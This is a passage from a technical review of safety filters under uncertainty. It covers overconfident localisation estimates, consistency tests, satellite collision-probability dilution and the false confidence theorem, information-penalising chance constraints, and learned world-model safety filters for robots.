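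Rønning and colleagues also tried adding a shared error for each scan to the noise model. This produced a consistent covariance only if they assumed a shared error of 1.1 metres, 277 times what the scans showed. They conclude that the missing uncertainty is in the map, which the programs treat as exact. GLIM, a program that processes a window of scans together, was much less overconfident but still far from consistent.

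The table converts these results into the factor k and the real risk for a drone at its 0.1% margin. The conversion is rough because it assumes unbiased Gaussian errors and the same k in every direction.

| Estimator | NEES relative to the consistent value | k | Real risk |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Driving trackers, after tuning | 2.3 | 1.5 | 2% |
| Extended Kalman filter, landmarks, worst setting | 4.1 | 2.0 | 6% |
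| Driving trackers, before tuning | 4.4 to 5.6 | 2.1 to 2.4 | 7% to 10% |
| GLIM (median) | 30 | 5.4 | 29% |
| Four laser-scan programs, easy tracks (medians) | 570 to 6.7 million | 24 to 2,600 | 45% to 50% |
| Nonlinear filter from the battery and navigation study | 1,300 to 4,100 | 36 to 64 | 47% to 48% |

Learned perception adds further errors that these cases don't include.

### Predicted and actual collisions

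One can test a planner by comparing its average believed risk with the frequency of harm, since the two should be equal. Serfling, Doll and Radkhah-Lens (2026) did this in *Chance-Constrained MPPI under State and Dynamic Object Prediction Uncertainty*, using a simulated robot in a corridor full of pedestrians. The planner limited the collision probability to 5% at each time step. The researchers then made both the robot's position estimate and its predictions of the pedestrians' movements overconfident.

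In the most crowded scene, the average predicted risk was 0.09%, but the robot was in collision in 4.8% of time steps, counting any distance below 0.8 metres as a collision. The predictions had a Brier score (mean squared error) of 0.047, barely better than the 0.048 a planner would get by always predicting zero risk.

Serfling and colleagues also cite several earlier studies with the opposite result, in which collisions were much rarer than the limit allowed. Planners often use approximations that overstate the risk, such as the union bound. This caution can compensate for an overconfident belief, but it is not guaranteed to be enough.

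### What a passed test leaves open

A system in operation can't compute its NEES, because it doesn't have the true state. It can compute the normalised innovation squared, or NIS:

NIS = νᵀ S⁻¹ ν, with S = H P Hᵀ + R

The innovation ν is the difference between a reading and the value the filter predicted. The matrix H describes how the reading depends on the state, P is the covariance before the update, and R is the assumed sensor noise. If the model is correct, the average normalized innovation squared (NIS) equals the number of measured quantities.

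The NIS can miss a constant sensor bias. If a sensor always reads 8 metres short, the estimate shifts by 8 metres too, and later readings agree with the predictions. *5G ISAC-Based UAV Detection and 3-D Tracking Using Uplink Sounding Reference Signals* (2026) describes a simulated drone tracker with roughly this problem. Its NIS averaged 0.55, while a consistent filter would average 3, so the filter looked too cautious. But its NEES averaged 23.3 instead of the consistent value of 4, partly because of a steady range error of about 8 metres.

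Wrong noise settings can also cancel out in the average NIS. Chen and colleagues simulated a moving particle and gave the filter four wrong noise levels, one of them almost three times the true value and another about 40% too low. The average NIS was exactly what a correct filter would produce. Only the spread of the NIS values revealed the error, so Chen and colleagues recommend checking the whole distribution.

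The NEES has a similar weakness, because it combines all directions into one number. Suppose a drone moves in two dimensions, and its reported standard deviation is too small by a factor of 1.32 toward a wall and too large by a factor of 2 parallel to it. The average NEES is 1.75 + 0.25 = 2, the value expected for a consistent filter, but a margin meant to limit the risk of collision to 0.1% leaves a real risk of about 1%.

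Both tests reveal little about rare events, because typical errors dominate the averages. For example, an estimator's error might be Gaussian with standard deviation 0.92·s in 99% of cases, while in the other 1% the drone is 4·s closer to the wall than estimated. The average NEES is then 1, as it should be, but the real risk at the 0.1% margin is just over 1%, with nearly all the collisions coming from the rare large errors.

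Chance also limits what the tests can detect. With 100 independent runs and one state variable, an average NEES between 0.74 and 1.30 passes at the 95% level. An estimator that understates s by a factor of 1.12 would pass more often than not, even though the real risk at the 0.1% margin would be almost three times as high. Using more time steps from the same run doesn't help much. Rønning and colleagues found a correlation of about 0.99 between consecutive errors, so 1,000 scans estimate the average about as precisely as six independent ones.

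Researchers often omit even these limited tests. According to Sansoni and Tosetti, chi-squared tests became rare in SLAM research after the field adopted benchmarks that measure only accuracy.

Rønning and colleagues propose a test that uses a second estimator instead of the true state. If the two estimates differ by much more than their reported covariances allow, at least one estimator is overconfident. This would be the case, for instance, if they reported standard deviations of 1 and 2 millimetres but regularly disagreed by 2 centimetres. The test assumes that the two errors aren't negatively correlated. With it, they found overconfidence in every pair of laser-scan programs on the easy tracks. Agreement doesn't rule out overconfidence, because comparing the estimates cancels any error they share.

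A system can also respond wrongly to a large innovation. Many estimators discard readings that differ too much from the prediction, assuming the sensor is faulty. If the estimate is wrong instead, this rule discards the data that could correct it. ispace (2023), the company that built the Hakuto-R lunar lander, gives this as the most likely cause of the lander's loss in April 2023. The measured altitude rose sharply as the lander passed over a cliff about 3 kilometres high at the rim of a crater. The software treated the correct readings as a sensor fault and ignored the altitude sensor from then on. The estimated altitude reached zero while the lander was still about 5 kilometres above the surface. The lander kept descending slowly until it ran out of fuel, and then probably fell to the ground.

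## Can greater uncertainty make danger look smaller?

A filter with a vague belief and a small unsafe set can let a system head for a collision, even if the belief is exactly what the data justify. Satellite operators have struggled with this problem since the early 2000s and call it probability dilution.

### Two satellites on a collision course

Objects in orbit usually pass each other so fast that only their offset at right angles to their relative velocity matters. They collide if the length of this two-dimensional offset is at most R, the sum of their radii. Suppose the tracking data give an estimated miss distance D, with an independent Gaussian error of standard deviation S in each of the two directions. If the operator starts with a flat prior, which favours no offset over any other, the belief is a Gaussian around the estimate. The collision probability is the integral of its density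 over a disc of radius R:

P = ∫∫ (1/(2πS²)) · exp(−((u − D)² + v²)/(2S²)) du dv, over u² + v² ≤ R²

If the best estimate is a direct hit, then D = 0, and polar coordinates give

P = 1 − exp(−R²/(2S²))

With R = 10 metres and S = 1 kilometre, the collision probability is 0.00005. According to *Satellite Conjunction Assessment Risk Analysis for “Dilution Region” Events* (Hejduk, Snow and Newman, 2019), operators typically act only at 0.0001 or above. They would therefore not act here, even though the best estimate is that the two objects will collide head-on.

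For other values of D, a simple approximation works when R is small. The density then hardly varies across the disc, so P is roughly the disc's area times the density at its centre:

P ≈ (R²/(2S²)) · exp(−D²/(2S²))

As S grows, the exponential factor rises toward one while the first factor keeps falling. Setting the derivative to zero shows that P peaks at S = D/√2, where it equals R²/(e·D²). For R = 10 metres and an estimated miss distance of 200 metres:

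| S | Collision probability | Alarm at 0.0001? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 50 m | 0.000007 | No |
| 100 m | 0.00068 | Yes |
| 141 m (peak) | 0.00092 | Yes |
| 500 m | 0.00018 | Yes |
| 1 km | 0.00005 | No |

The probability is low in both cases, at 50 metres because the data show that the objects will miss, and at 1 kilometre because the data show very little.

Greater uncertainty also makes the alarm less likely to detect a real collision course. If two objects are heading for a direct hit, the estimate D varies with the tracking errors, and the factor exp(−D²/(2S²)) is equally likely to take any value between 0 and 1. An alarm set at level a therefore misses the collision with probability 2aS²/R², or always if this exceeds one. Balch, Martin and Ferson (2019), in *Satellite Conjunction Analysis and the False Confidence Theorem*, calculate the detection rate for an alarm level of 0.00044, at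 which a NASA group treated an encounter as high risk. The alarm catches 91.2% of head-on collisions when S is 10 times R, 64.8% when it is 20 times R, and none above about 34 times R. For a combined radius of 5 metres, that limit is about 170 metres, and tracking errors are usually hundreds of metres.

### The false confidence theorem

Balch and colleagues blame a basic rule of probability, under which any belief an analyst does not give to "collision" goes to "no collision". They argue that an analyst with poor data should give little belief to either.

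Their theorem concerns a fixed unknown quantity θ and random data X whose distribution depends on θ. For each data set, the method of inference produces a probability density over the possible values of θ. The theorem assumes that, whatever θ is, this density has a finite peak for almost every data set. Then for every θ, and for every α and p strictly between 0 and 1, there is a set A that does not contain θ and for which

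Pr_θ( Bel_X(A) ≥ 1 − α ) ≥ p

Bel_X(A) is the probability the method assigns to A, and Pr_θ is the frequency over repeated data sets with the same θ. So there is always some false claim to which the method will almost always assign a probability close to 1.

The proof constructs such a claim. Let η be a height that the peak of the density stays below with probability at least p, and let B be a region of size α/η around θ. Whenever the peak is below η, B receives a probability of at most α, so the region outside B receives at least 1 − α, although θ is not there. For instance, a Gaussian belief about a drone's position with s = 1 metre has a peak density of about 0.4 per metre. The 2.5-centimetre interval around the drone's true position therefore never receives more than 1% probability, and the false claim that the drone is outside that interval always receives at least 99%.

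Balch and colleagues acknowledge that nobody would ask about an interval around an unknown answer, so the theorem alone doesn't show that any practical question is affected. Their argument depends on the satellite example, where the practical question does concern a small region.

As a remedy, they propose the Martin–Liu validity criterion, which requires that

Pr_θ( Bel_X(A) ≥ 1 − α ) ≤ α

for every α and every A that does not contain θ. A method may give a false claim 99% belief, for example, in at most 1% of data sets. By the theorem, no method that always produces such a density can satisfy this, but an ordinary confidence region can. A 99% region contains the true value in at least 99% of data sets. The analyst gives 99% belief to any claim that holds throughout the region and zero belief to every other claim. A false claim can hold throughout the region only if the region misses the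 true value, which happens at most 1% of the time. If the region includes both collisions and misses, the analyst gives zero belief to both.

For satellites, Balch and colleagues recommend drawing an uncertainty ellipsoid around each estimated position and acting whenever the two ellipsoids overlap or come within the satellites' combined radius of each other. An ellipsoid that extends four standard deviations from the estimate contains the satellite about 99.9% of the time, so two satellites on a collision course escape detection at most 0.227% of the time. This cap assumes unbiased Gaussian errors with the covariance the tracker reports, and it would not hold if the tracker understated the covariance. If there is time, the operator can respond to an overlap by collecting more data to shrink the ellipsoids instead of manoeuvring immediately.

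### Is the low probability wrong?

A Bayesian can reply that 0.00005 is the correct probability given the data. Suppose the true offsets of a million encounters are spread evenly over a disc with a radius of 10 kilometres. With R = 10 metres, on average one of the million is on a collision course. The flat prior is then correct, and so is the belief. Of all encounters whose estimate is a direct hit with S = 1 kilometre, 1 in 20,000 would end in a collision.

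The table compares the probability alarm with a second rule, under which the operator acts if a 99.9% confidence circle for the offset touches the collision disc. The circle has a radius of 3.72·S.

| S | Rule | Manoeuvres per million encounters | Collision courses detected |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 50 m | Probability of 0.0001 or more | about 270 | 99.5% |
| 50 m | 99.9% circle | about 380 | 99.9% or more |
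| 1 km | Probability of 0.0001 or more | 0 | 0% |
| 1 km | 99.9% circle | about 139,000 | 99.9% or more |

The rules nearly agree when tracking is good, but when it is poor, one rule never detects a collision course and the other requires 139,000 manoeuvres to prevent one collision. The two sides use different frequencies. Balch and colleagues consider how often a collision course receives a low probability, which is always the case at S = 1 kilometre. Bayesians consider how often an encounter with a low probability is a collision course, which is true of about one in a million such encounters.

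Balch and colleagues accept that a Bayesian analysis could control the frequency of collisions if its prior reflected how crowded the orbits are. They doubt anyone will have such a prior soon. A flat prior seems reasonable for two unrelated objects, but not for two spacecraft about to dock.

NASA's analysts agree that a diluted probability does not prove safety. Hejduk and Snow (2019), in *Satellite Conjunction “Probability,” “Possibility,” and “Plausibility”*, write that low values "do not allow a conclusion that the situation is safe". Hejduk and colleagues compare the problem to two cars in a large car park. If we know only that both cars are somewhere in it, they are probably not side by side, but we have not shown that they are far apart.

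They still recommend treating a diluted probability like any other, so that an operator manoeuvres only when the evidence justifies it. A manoeuvre has its own risks, such as a stuck thruster, and interrupts the mission. Operators also accept the risk of collisions they can't foresee. By the estimates Hejduk and colleagues used in 2019, about 500,000 pieces of debris were at least 1 centimetre across, but the catalogue held only about 22,000 objects.

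They tested the alternatives on about 11,000 encounters of 12 NASA spacecraft, concentrating on those with diluted probabilities. Two days before closest approach, the ordinary alarm called for action in 48 cases, and a rule based on a 95% ellipse did so in 364. A third rule called for action in 95 cases. It uses the maximum probability, which is the highest value P would reach if S shrank while D stayed the same.

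Using the maximum probability removes the odd fall in the curve but not the false confidence. In the example with R = 10 metres, the maximum exceeds 0.0001 only when the estimated miss distance is below about 607 metres. With S = 1 kilometre, the estimate is larger than that in 83% of head-on collisions, so this rule would miss them.

Balch and colleagues call NASA's position an "ill-advised tolerance to blind risk", though they concede that current tracking may not allow an acceptable balance between collisions and manoeuvres. The comparison with untracked debris is also imperfect, because an operator can request more tracking of a catalogued object. Hejduk and Snow describe a sequential test, developed by Carpenter and Markley, that can use the extra data. It compares the likelihood of a collision in this encounter with the general likelihood for the same two objects, and updates the ratio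 as data arrive. The operator acts if the ratio is above an upper threshold, dismisses the encounter if it is below a lower one, and otherwise waits for more data.

### Testing the miss distance directly

Some statisticians prefer to draw conclusions about the miss distance without first forming a belief about the offset. In *Confidence in confidence distributions!*, Cunen, Hjort and Schweder (2020) measure confidence in a collision by how often the data would give an estimate larger than the one observed if the true distance were exactly R. For R = 2, S = 2.5 and an estimate of 5, this confidence is 22%, while the Bayesian probability of a collision is about 5%. In a simulated glancing collision, their method wrongly gave more than 95% confidence to a miss in only 5% of data sets, however noisy the data. This confidence isn't a probability of collision. For an estimate of 200 metres with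 R = 10 metres and S = 1 kilometre, it would be 98%, because such poor data are almost no evidence against a collision.

In *Response to the comment Confidence in confidence distributions!*, Martin, Balch and Ferson (2021) object that this method is reliable only for one-sided claims, such as "the distance is less than R". When the true distance was 2, it often gave high confidence to the false claim that the distance was either below 1.5 or above 2.5. They concede that satellite navigators only need the one-sided claim. For other claims, they recommend building beliefs from nested confidence regions, which keeps the guarantee, although the resulting beliefs are not ordinary probabilities.

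Elkantassi, Chavez-Demoulin and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical Inference on the Miss Distance Compared to Collision Probability*, test the hypothesis that the miss distance is no larger than R. (One section of the paper prints the hypotheses the other way round, but the formula fits this version.) If the errors are equal in both directions, their p-value is

p = 1 − Φ((D − R)/S)

This is the formula for the drone at the wall, with a straight wall that touches the disc at the point nearest to the estimate. The whole disc lies beyond that wall, so p is never smaller than the collision probability. For an estimated miss distance of 200 metres, p rises from 0.007% at S = 50 metres to 42% at S = 1 kilometre. A low p-value is therefore evidence of a miss, but a low collision probability may not be.

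The formula uses an approximation that requires a small S. If S is much larger than R, a head-on collision produces a p-value below 0.01% about 0.1% of the time, ten times as often as it should. At a threshold of 0.01%, the test is nearly identical to the 99.9% circle and has a similar drawback. In real NASA data taken about 12 hours before closest approach, the collision probability reached 0.01% in 315 encounters. The p-value reached 0.01% in those and another 11,261. Raising the p-value threshold to 10% reduced the total to 5,246 but dropped 79 of the original 315. The data contain no actual collisions, so they can't show which warnings were justified.

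### Which belief filters are exposed?

Dilution can affect a filter that limits the probability of being in an unsafe set if that set is small compared with the spread of the belief. A wall isn't small in this sense. As long as the mean is on the safe side, more uncertainty raises the risk, so a Gaussian margin or a belief barrier for a wall becomes stricter. For the drone with m = 1 and the wall at 2 metres, the believed risk is 2.3% at s = 0.5, 16% at s = 1 and 42% at s = 5. Dilution doesn't affect shields based on the support either, since adding possible states can only remove allowed actions.

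A thin pole is different. Suppose the drone and the pole have a combined radius of 20 centimetres, and the pole's position is uncertain by s = 2 metres in each horizontal direction. The believed risk of touching the pole is at most 0.5% at any single point, so a filter with a 1% limit per step would let the drone fly straight through the pole's estimated position, even though a flight along that line has an 8% chance of hitting the pole. A 1% limit on the whole flight would prevent this, but if s were 20 metres, the flight's risk would be only 0.8% and the filter would allow it.

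Han and colleagues' belief barrier for an unknown number of objects has the same weakness. If the belief spreads one object evenly over 100 square metres and the danger zone covers one square metre, the expected number of objects in the zone is 0.01. A 5% risk limit allows up to 0.0513, so the robot may go anywhere in the area.

A designer can avoid dilution by replacing each small obstacle with a wall on the side nearest the system, as in the p-value calculation. The filter then becomes stricter as uncertainty grows, and a single pole whose position is poorly known can block a whole room. Correcting an overconfident belief would not prevent dilution, because all these calculations already assume that the belief is correct.

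### When a limit rewards ignorance

An agent that chooses whether to use a sensor can gain from not using it, even if the unsafe set isn't small. Suppose a hazard is present 1% of the time and the limit on believed risk is 1%. A free alarm detects 90% of hazards and goes off in 10% of safe cases.

An agent that doesn't look has a believed risk of exactly 1%, so it may always proceed. If it looks, the alarm goes off with probability 0.01 × 0.9 + 0.99 × 0.1, or 10.8%. After an alarm, the believed risk is 0.009/0.108, or 8.3%, and the agent must stop. Without an alarm, the risk is 0.11%. Looking therefore cuts the overall chance of harm from 1% to 0.1%, but the agent can complete only 89.2% of its runs. If its reward depends on completed runs, it does better by not looking.

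Whether looking pays depends on where the limit lies:

| Limit on believed risk | Runs completed without looking | Runs completed with looking |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5% | 0% | 89.2% |
| 1% | 100% | 89.2% |
| 10% | 100% | 100% |

Blau (1974), in *Stochastic Programming and Decision Analysis*, gave an early example of this in chance-constrained programming, the general method of optimising under limits on probability. In his example, information has negative value, and perfect information is worse than imperfect information. The same can happen here. The agent loses 0.5% of its runs with a detector that catches half the hazards and never gives a false alarm, but 1% with a perfect detector.

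In ordinary decision theory, free information can't hurt an agent, because the agent can ignore it. *Value of Information under Imprecise Probabilities* (2026) shows that this also holds for agents that judge a plan by its worst expected result over a set of probability distributions, but only if they may follow a plan that ignores the signal. A limit on each belief removes that option, because an agent that has heard the alarm isn't allowed to act as if it hadn't.

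Blau's example started a long dispute. Charnes and Cooper, the founders of chance-constrained programming, answered him in *A Comment on Blau's Dilemma in “Stochastic Programming” and Bayesian Decision Analysis* (1975). Hogan, Morris and Thompson went further than Blau in *Decision Problems Under Risk and Chance Constrained Programming* (1981), calling chance-constrained programming "seriously deficient as a modeling technique". Jagannathan later removed the anomaly by adding a utility function. LaValle replied in *Response to “Use of Sample Information in Stochastic Recourse and Chance-Constrained Programming Models”* (1987) that this created a different problem and left Blau's example intact. Nau used one of Jagannathan's examples in *Blau's Dilemma Revisited* (1987) to show how hard it is to explain the value of information under a chance constraint.

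### Limits that don't punish looking

One solution is to limit the average risk of a whole plan, fixed before the agent looks. Ignoring the alarm is then an allowed plan with a total risk of 1%, so looking can't make the agent worse off. Execution risk works this way if the planner carries the limit forward correctly. But the agent may then proceed after an alarm despite a known risk of 8.3%, the kind of case Zhitnikov and Indelman wanted to exclude. Their limit on every future belief excludes it but can lead a planner to choose routes on which it learns less. A designer can't fully avoid this conflict with limits alone, because any rule that allows a 1% risk and forbids an 8.3% risk can leave the agent worse off for hearing the alarm.

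Another option is to assign a penalty to harm. Let a completed run be worth 1 point and an accident carry a penalty of C points. An agent that always proceeds scores 1 − 0.01·C on average, and one that stops at the alarm scores 0.892 − 0.001·C. Stopping is better if C is above 12. Below that, the agent can ignore the alarm without lowering its average score.

Climate economists have adopted this approach for temperature targets, where new information can also show that no remaining policy meets the limit. *Operationalizing climate targets under learning* (Neubersch, Held and Otto, 2014) weighs the cost of cutting emissions against the risk of overshooting the target. A newer framework by Avakumović and Blanz treats quantified damages and a precautionary target separately (University of Hamburg, *New Study Combines Target and Cost-Risk Trade-off based Approaches for Decision Making*, 2026).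 A penalty alone does not cap the probability of harm, and the result depends on the value of C, which people may not agree on.

A designer can also keep the sensor on at all times, so that the agent can't choose whether to use it. The limit on each belief then works as intended, and harm falls to 0.1%. However, a designer who leaves the sensor out gets more completed runs and still meets the 1% limit. To prevent this, a regulator could compare the total expected harm of both designs, or set the limit below the risk that remains without any sensor. For example, a limit of 0.5% would stop an agent without a sensor from ever proceeding.

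A limit that low isn't always practical. In the satellite example, the risk without tracking is one in a million. If an operator with S = 1 kilometre set the alarm at that level, it would catch about 98% of collision courses, but the operator would make about 78,000 manoeuvres for each collision prevented.

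## What goes wrong when the belief is learned from sensor data?

Most of the filters so far rely on a model written by an engineer, with named states such as a drone's position. Nobody can write such a model for some tasks, such as lifting an open bag of sweets, which would require equations for the soft bag, the gripper and every sweet. One alternative is a latent world model, a neural network that compresses camera images and other readings into an internal state (a long list of numbers) and predicts how that state changes with the robot's actions. The network learns from recordings what to keep in the internal state, and it may drop the quantity that makes an action dangerous.

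### How a latent safety filter works

Nakamura, Peters and Bajcsy (2025), in *Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis*, introduced a filter that does all its safety calculations on the internal state. It has five parts:

1. The encoder combines the latest observation with the model's own prediction to produce the current internal state z.
2. The learned dynamics predict the next internal state z′ for any action a.
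3. The failure classifier ℓ(z) gives a positive number if z looks safe and a negative one if it looks like a failure. It learns from recordings with labelled failures.
4. The safety value V(z) measures how close the robot will come to failure from z if it acts as safely as it can.
5. The switch predicts the internal state after the proposed action. If the safety value there is at or below a threshold, a fallback policy takes over and picks the action with the highest safety value.

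The safety value satisfies

V(z) = min{ ℓ(z), maxₐ E[V(z′)] }

Because of the minimum, V is already negative if every action now leads to a spill two steps later, even though nothing has spilled yet. A reinforcement learning algorithm approximates V using futures that the world model generates, so the robot doesn't have to cause more spills to learn V.

In one simulated task, a robot arm had to lift a green block from between two red ones without toppling them. In a recording of a failure, the safety value turned negative at step 14, when the red blocks began to tip, but the classifier detected the failure only at step 28, when they had fallen over. Over 50 runs, the filter cut the share of runs with a toppled block from 36% to 20%. On a real robot, a poorly trained policy often spilled about 85% of a bag of Skittles. With the filter, it spilled 5% or more in only one run.

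The safety value isn't a probability, so this filter can't compare a believed risk with a limit. Like execution risk, the safety value averages over what may happen next, so it can hide a very dangerous case. Nakamura and colleagues mention that a designer could replace the average with a measure of the worst outcomes.

### Is the internal state a belief?

The internal state of a learned world model resembles a belief state. The recurrent state-space model, a latent world model widely used for images, works in the same two steps as Bayes' rule. It predicts a distribution over the next internal state, then corrects it with the new observation. *Biased Dreams* (Berger, Frauenknecht and colleagues, 2026) describes the result as a belief state, and the survey *Towards Safe World Models* (2026) defines a world model as something that constructs an "internal state or belief".

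A latent model's distribution covers the network's own coordinates, not physical quantities such as positions or temperatures, and its width is an unreliable measure of uncertainty. *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures* (Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy, 2025) found that the variance its model predicted did not accurately reflect the randomness of the transitions. Some latent models have no distribution. The one for the Skittles task predicts a single next state from the last three frames.

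Designed and learned beliefs differ even more in how they treat unknown quantities. The drone in the canyon had no wind sensor, but its belief gave gusts a probability of 10% because the designer had put wind in the model. If a learned encoder never represents the wind, the model cannot assign any uncertainty to it. In *How Well Do Latent World Models Understand Partially Observable Safety Constraints?*, Kim, Nakamura and Bajcsy (2025) call a variable missing from the internal state an "unknown unknown". In their terms, the wind in the drone's model would be a "known unknown".

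A network can average over a variable it doesn't represent. If half the bottles in its recordings were full, a well-trained model should give a steep pour roughly a 50% chance of spilling. That estimate is right only if new bottles are full as often as the recorded ones, and the model can't refine it using evidence about a particular bottle.

### Estimation gaps and prediction gaps

Kim and colleagues distinguish two failures. In an estimation gap, the observations don't reveal whether the system is violating the safety constraint now. In a prediction gap, the observations reveal a violation once it has happened, but the model can't reliably predict it from earlier observations.

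Kim and colleagues produced an estimation gap by having a robot arm hold a pan of wax on a hot plate. The filter had to lift the pan before the wax passed 72 °C, but a colour camera can't measure temperature. A filter with colour images alone failed in 17 of 20 trials. With an infrared camera as well, it lifted the pan every time.

The image-only filter intervened, often well before the limit, but its fallback policy usually left the pan where it was. In a simulation that suggests why, a vehicle starts on a hot disc, and the colour image shows burn marks only after the vehicle has left the disc. The filter trained on colour images made the vehicle stop on the disc, where it overheated but no burn mark appeared. The filter with infrared images moved the vehicle off in time. The colour-image classifier had learned to recognise visible signs of failure, so the fallback policy avoided burn marks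 rather than overheating.

For the prediction gap, the robot tilted an opaque bottle that was either empty or full of rice. A spill is easy to see, but a colour image doesn't show whether the bottle is full. In 50 trials with a full bottle, the image-only model predicted a spill probability below 20% for over half of the action sequences that caused one. With a touch sensor on the robot's finger, this happened only once. Half the training recordings used an empty bottle, so the hidden contents alone would not explain such low probabilities. The model also seems to have been overconfident.

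### Measuring what the images reveal

Kim and colleagues measure an estimation gap by the mutual information between an observation X and the safety label Y, which is either "safe" or "unsafe":

I(Y; X) = H(Y) − H(Y | X)

H(Y) is the entropy of the safety label, which measures how uncertain the label is before seeing the observation, and H(Y | X) is the uncertainty that remains afterwards. Dividing the difference between them by H(Y) gives a score from 0, when the observation carries no information about safety, to 1, when it fully determines the label. Since the remaining uncertainty is hard to compute, the score instead uses the average log error of a simple linear classifier trained on the encoder's output. That error can't be smaller than the true remaining uncertainty, so the estimated score is a lower bound on the true one, up to sampling error.

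For the wax, mutual information was 0.22 with colour images and 0.80 with infrared images. Measuring accuracy instead would have hidden much of this difference, since the accuracies were 87% and 97%. If 10% of moments are unsafe, a classifier that labels every moment safe is 90% accurate but has a mutual information of zero.

In the rice task, colour images scored 0.96 on mutual information with the current label, because the label records a visible spill. This measure therefore misses gaps in a model's ability to predict future outcomes. To look for such gaps, Kim and colleagues had each model predict 16 steps ahead and compared the predicted outcomes with the real ones. The two rice models had almost the same overall score, but when they disagreed, the model with the touch sensor was right about 75% of the time.

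Both tests need labels for the hidden danger. In the wax task, the labels came from the infrared camera, which means the designers already knew that temperature mattered. A low score can also mean that a linear classifier failed to extract information that the encoder contains.

### Two remedies and what they cost

For the wax, Kim and colleagues trained a third model that receives only colour images but has to reconstruct both the colour and the infrared image, so the robot needs the infrared camera only during training. The table gives the wax's brightness in the infrared image when each filter intervened, with overheating starting at 0.75.

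| Filter | Pan lifted (20 trials) | Brightness at intervention (mean ± standard deviation) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Colour images only | 15% | 0.59 ± 0.30 |
| Colour and infrared | 100% | 0.70 ± 0.07 |
| Colour only, infrared during training | 100% | 0.52 ± 0.21 |

The third model's images revealed no more about the current temperature than before, with a mutual information score of 0.15. The model probably learned that lifting the pan cools the wax. Its filter could identify the right action but not when to take it, so it intervened earlier and less consistently than the filter with an infrared camera.

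For the rice, they left the model alone and lowered the predicted spill probability at which the filter stops the robot. Using conformal prediction on 50 recorded spills, they chose thresholds that should let through at most about 12% of the action sequences that cause a spill. The threshold came out at 2% for the image-only model and 24% for the one with touch. Each filter then had 50 runs with a full bottle and 50 with an empty one:

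| | Images only | Images and touch |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Full bottle: robot poured | 14% | 14% |
| Empty bottle: robot poured | 18% | 60% |

Calibration made the two filters equally safe, but the image-only filter treats full and empty bottles almost alike and blocks 82% of the harmless pours. The 12% figure also depends on new runs resembling the calibration runs.

### Treating unfamiliar states as unsafe

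A world model can also be wrong about situations missing from its training recordings. Sometimes this makes the filter cautious. When Nakamura and colleagues trained a model of a car on recordings without right turns, the filter marked states as unsafe if only a right turn could save the car. But if the recordings lack the hazard itself, the filter can become too optimistic. Seo and colleagues give the example of a car that must stay out of a purple rectangle it never entered during training. When the model simulated the car driving in, the car's predicted position jumped to a safe place outside.

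Their method, UNISafe, therefore treats unfamiliar transitions as failures. It trains an ensemble of five or ten small networks, each of which predicts a Gaussian distribution for the next internal state. Their disagreement is

u = H(average of the predicted distributions) − average of H(each predicted distribution)

Here H is again a form of entropy. If the networks all predict the same broad distribution, the two terms are equal and u is zero, so ordinary randomness doesn't count as unfamiliarity. If they predict different outcomes, u is large. UNISafe replaces the failure classifier by

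min{ ℓ(z), κ(ε − u) }

where κ is a positive constant. This is negative whenever the disagreement exceeds the threshold ε, even if the predicted state looks safe. Because the safety value builds on this new classifier, the fallback policy steers away from unfamiliar situations before the robot reaches them.

Seo and colleagues tested it on a simulated arm that had to pull the middle block out of a stack of three, with 1,000 random starting positions:

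| Filter | Success | Failure | Unfinished | Actions filtered |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 58% | 41% | 1% | 0% |
| Plain latent filter | 68% | 30% | 1% | 7% |
| UNISafe | 72% | 20% | 8% | 38% |

When a real robot replayed 50 failed attempts at Jenga, the tower also collapsed less often with UNISafe than with the plain filter. If even the fallback action leads to an unfamiliar state, a version of the filter stops the robot and signals for help.

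The threshold ε comes from conformal prediction on held-out recordings. This guarantees a limit on how often the filter flags familiar transitions as unfamiliar, but not on how often it misses unfamiliar ones, which would be more useful. Seo and colleagues add that the world model may still predict a familiar transition wrongly, and that a separate ensemble may not capture the world model's real uncertainty.

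Berger and colleagues found that ensemble disagreement can fall even as prediction error grows. They started recurrent state-space models from unfamiliar states in four simulated control tasks and had them predict 50 steps without new observations. Disagreement began high but soon fell to the level seen from familiar states, while the error in predicted body positions kept growing. The predictions seemed to drift toward situations common in the training data, where the ensemble agrees. The models also predicted higher rewards than the same actions earned in the simulator. The study didn't test safety filters, but a filter trained mostly on safe recordings could similarly predict a return to safety that wouldn't happen.

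### Correcting for observed errors

The members of an ensemble can also make the same wrong prediction from the start. Cao and Bansal (2026), in *When World Models Lie*, trained a world model on 1,500 recordings of a simulated car and then added a slippery zone where the car moved 1.5 times faster. The ensemble disagreement measured by UNISafe stayed below its threshold until the car hit an obstacle. Another filter, ACoFi, compares the safety value with an updated estimate from the same world model. It also reacted too late, because both values came from the wrong model and were consistent with each other.

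Cao and Bansal instead measure the error directly. At each step, the model predicts an internal state ẑ, and the encoder then computes z from the new observation. The distance between them,

e = ‖z − ẑ‖

rose sharply when the car entered the slippery zone. Their filter draws a ball around the next predicted state, with a radius based on past errors, and searches it for the lowest safety value. It decides on that worst case instead of on the prediction itself, and in the test it steered the car away in time.

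The radius adapts as the robot moves. It is the (1 − αₜ) quantile of the errors so far, and after each step

αₜ₊₁ = αₜ + λ(α − missₜ)

where missₜ is 1 if the error exceeded the radius and 0 otherwise. With their settings of α = 0.2 and λ = 0.05, the radius starts from the 80th percentile of past errors. A miss lowers αₜ from 0.20 to 0.16, which moves the radius to the 84th percentile, while a step without a miss moves it to the 79th. In the long run, about one error in five exceeds the radius. A fixed maximum, set from calibration runs, stops the ball from growing so large that it contains physically meaningless states. The filter uses this maximum at the start, when it has little data.

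In a second simulation, a robot arm had to put a globe on a shelf without toppling a vase. With only the model's natural errors, the adaptive filter had the fewest failures and a success rate similar to the others'. When Cao and Bansal delayed the observations or changed the model's time step, the adaptive filter had the highest success rate, but UNISafe had fewer failures. UNISafe often stalled because it classified so many states as unfamiliar.

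In the hardware test's 480 runs, a robot arm replayed successful and failed throws of a tomato from a dustpan into a bin under each of four filters. All four prevented many failures under normal conditions. When the arm jerked the tomato out suddenly, only UNISafe and the adaptive filter prevented most failures. With delayed observations, the best competing filter prevented half as many failures as the adaptive one. The search for the worst case roughly doubled the computing time to 40 milliseconds per step, which is fast enough for a robot that acts 15 times a second.

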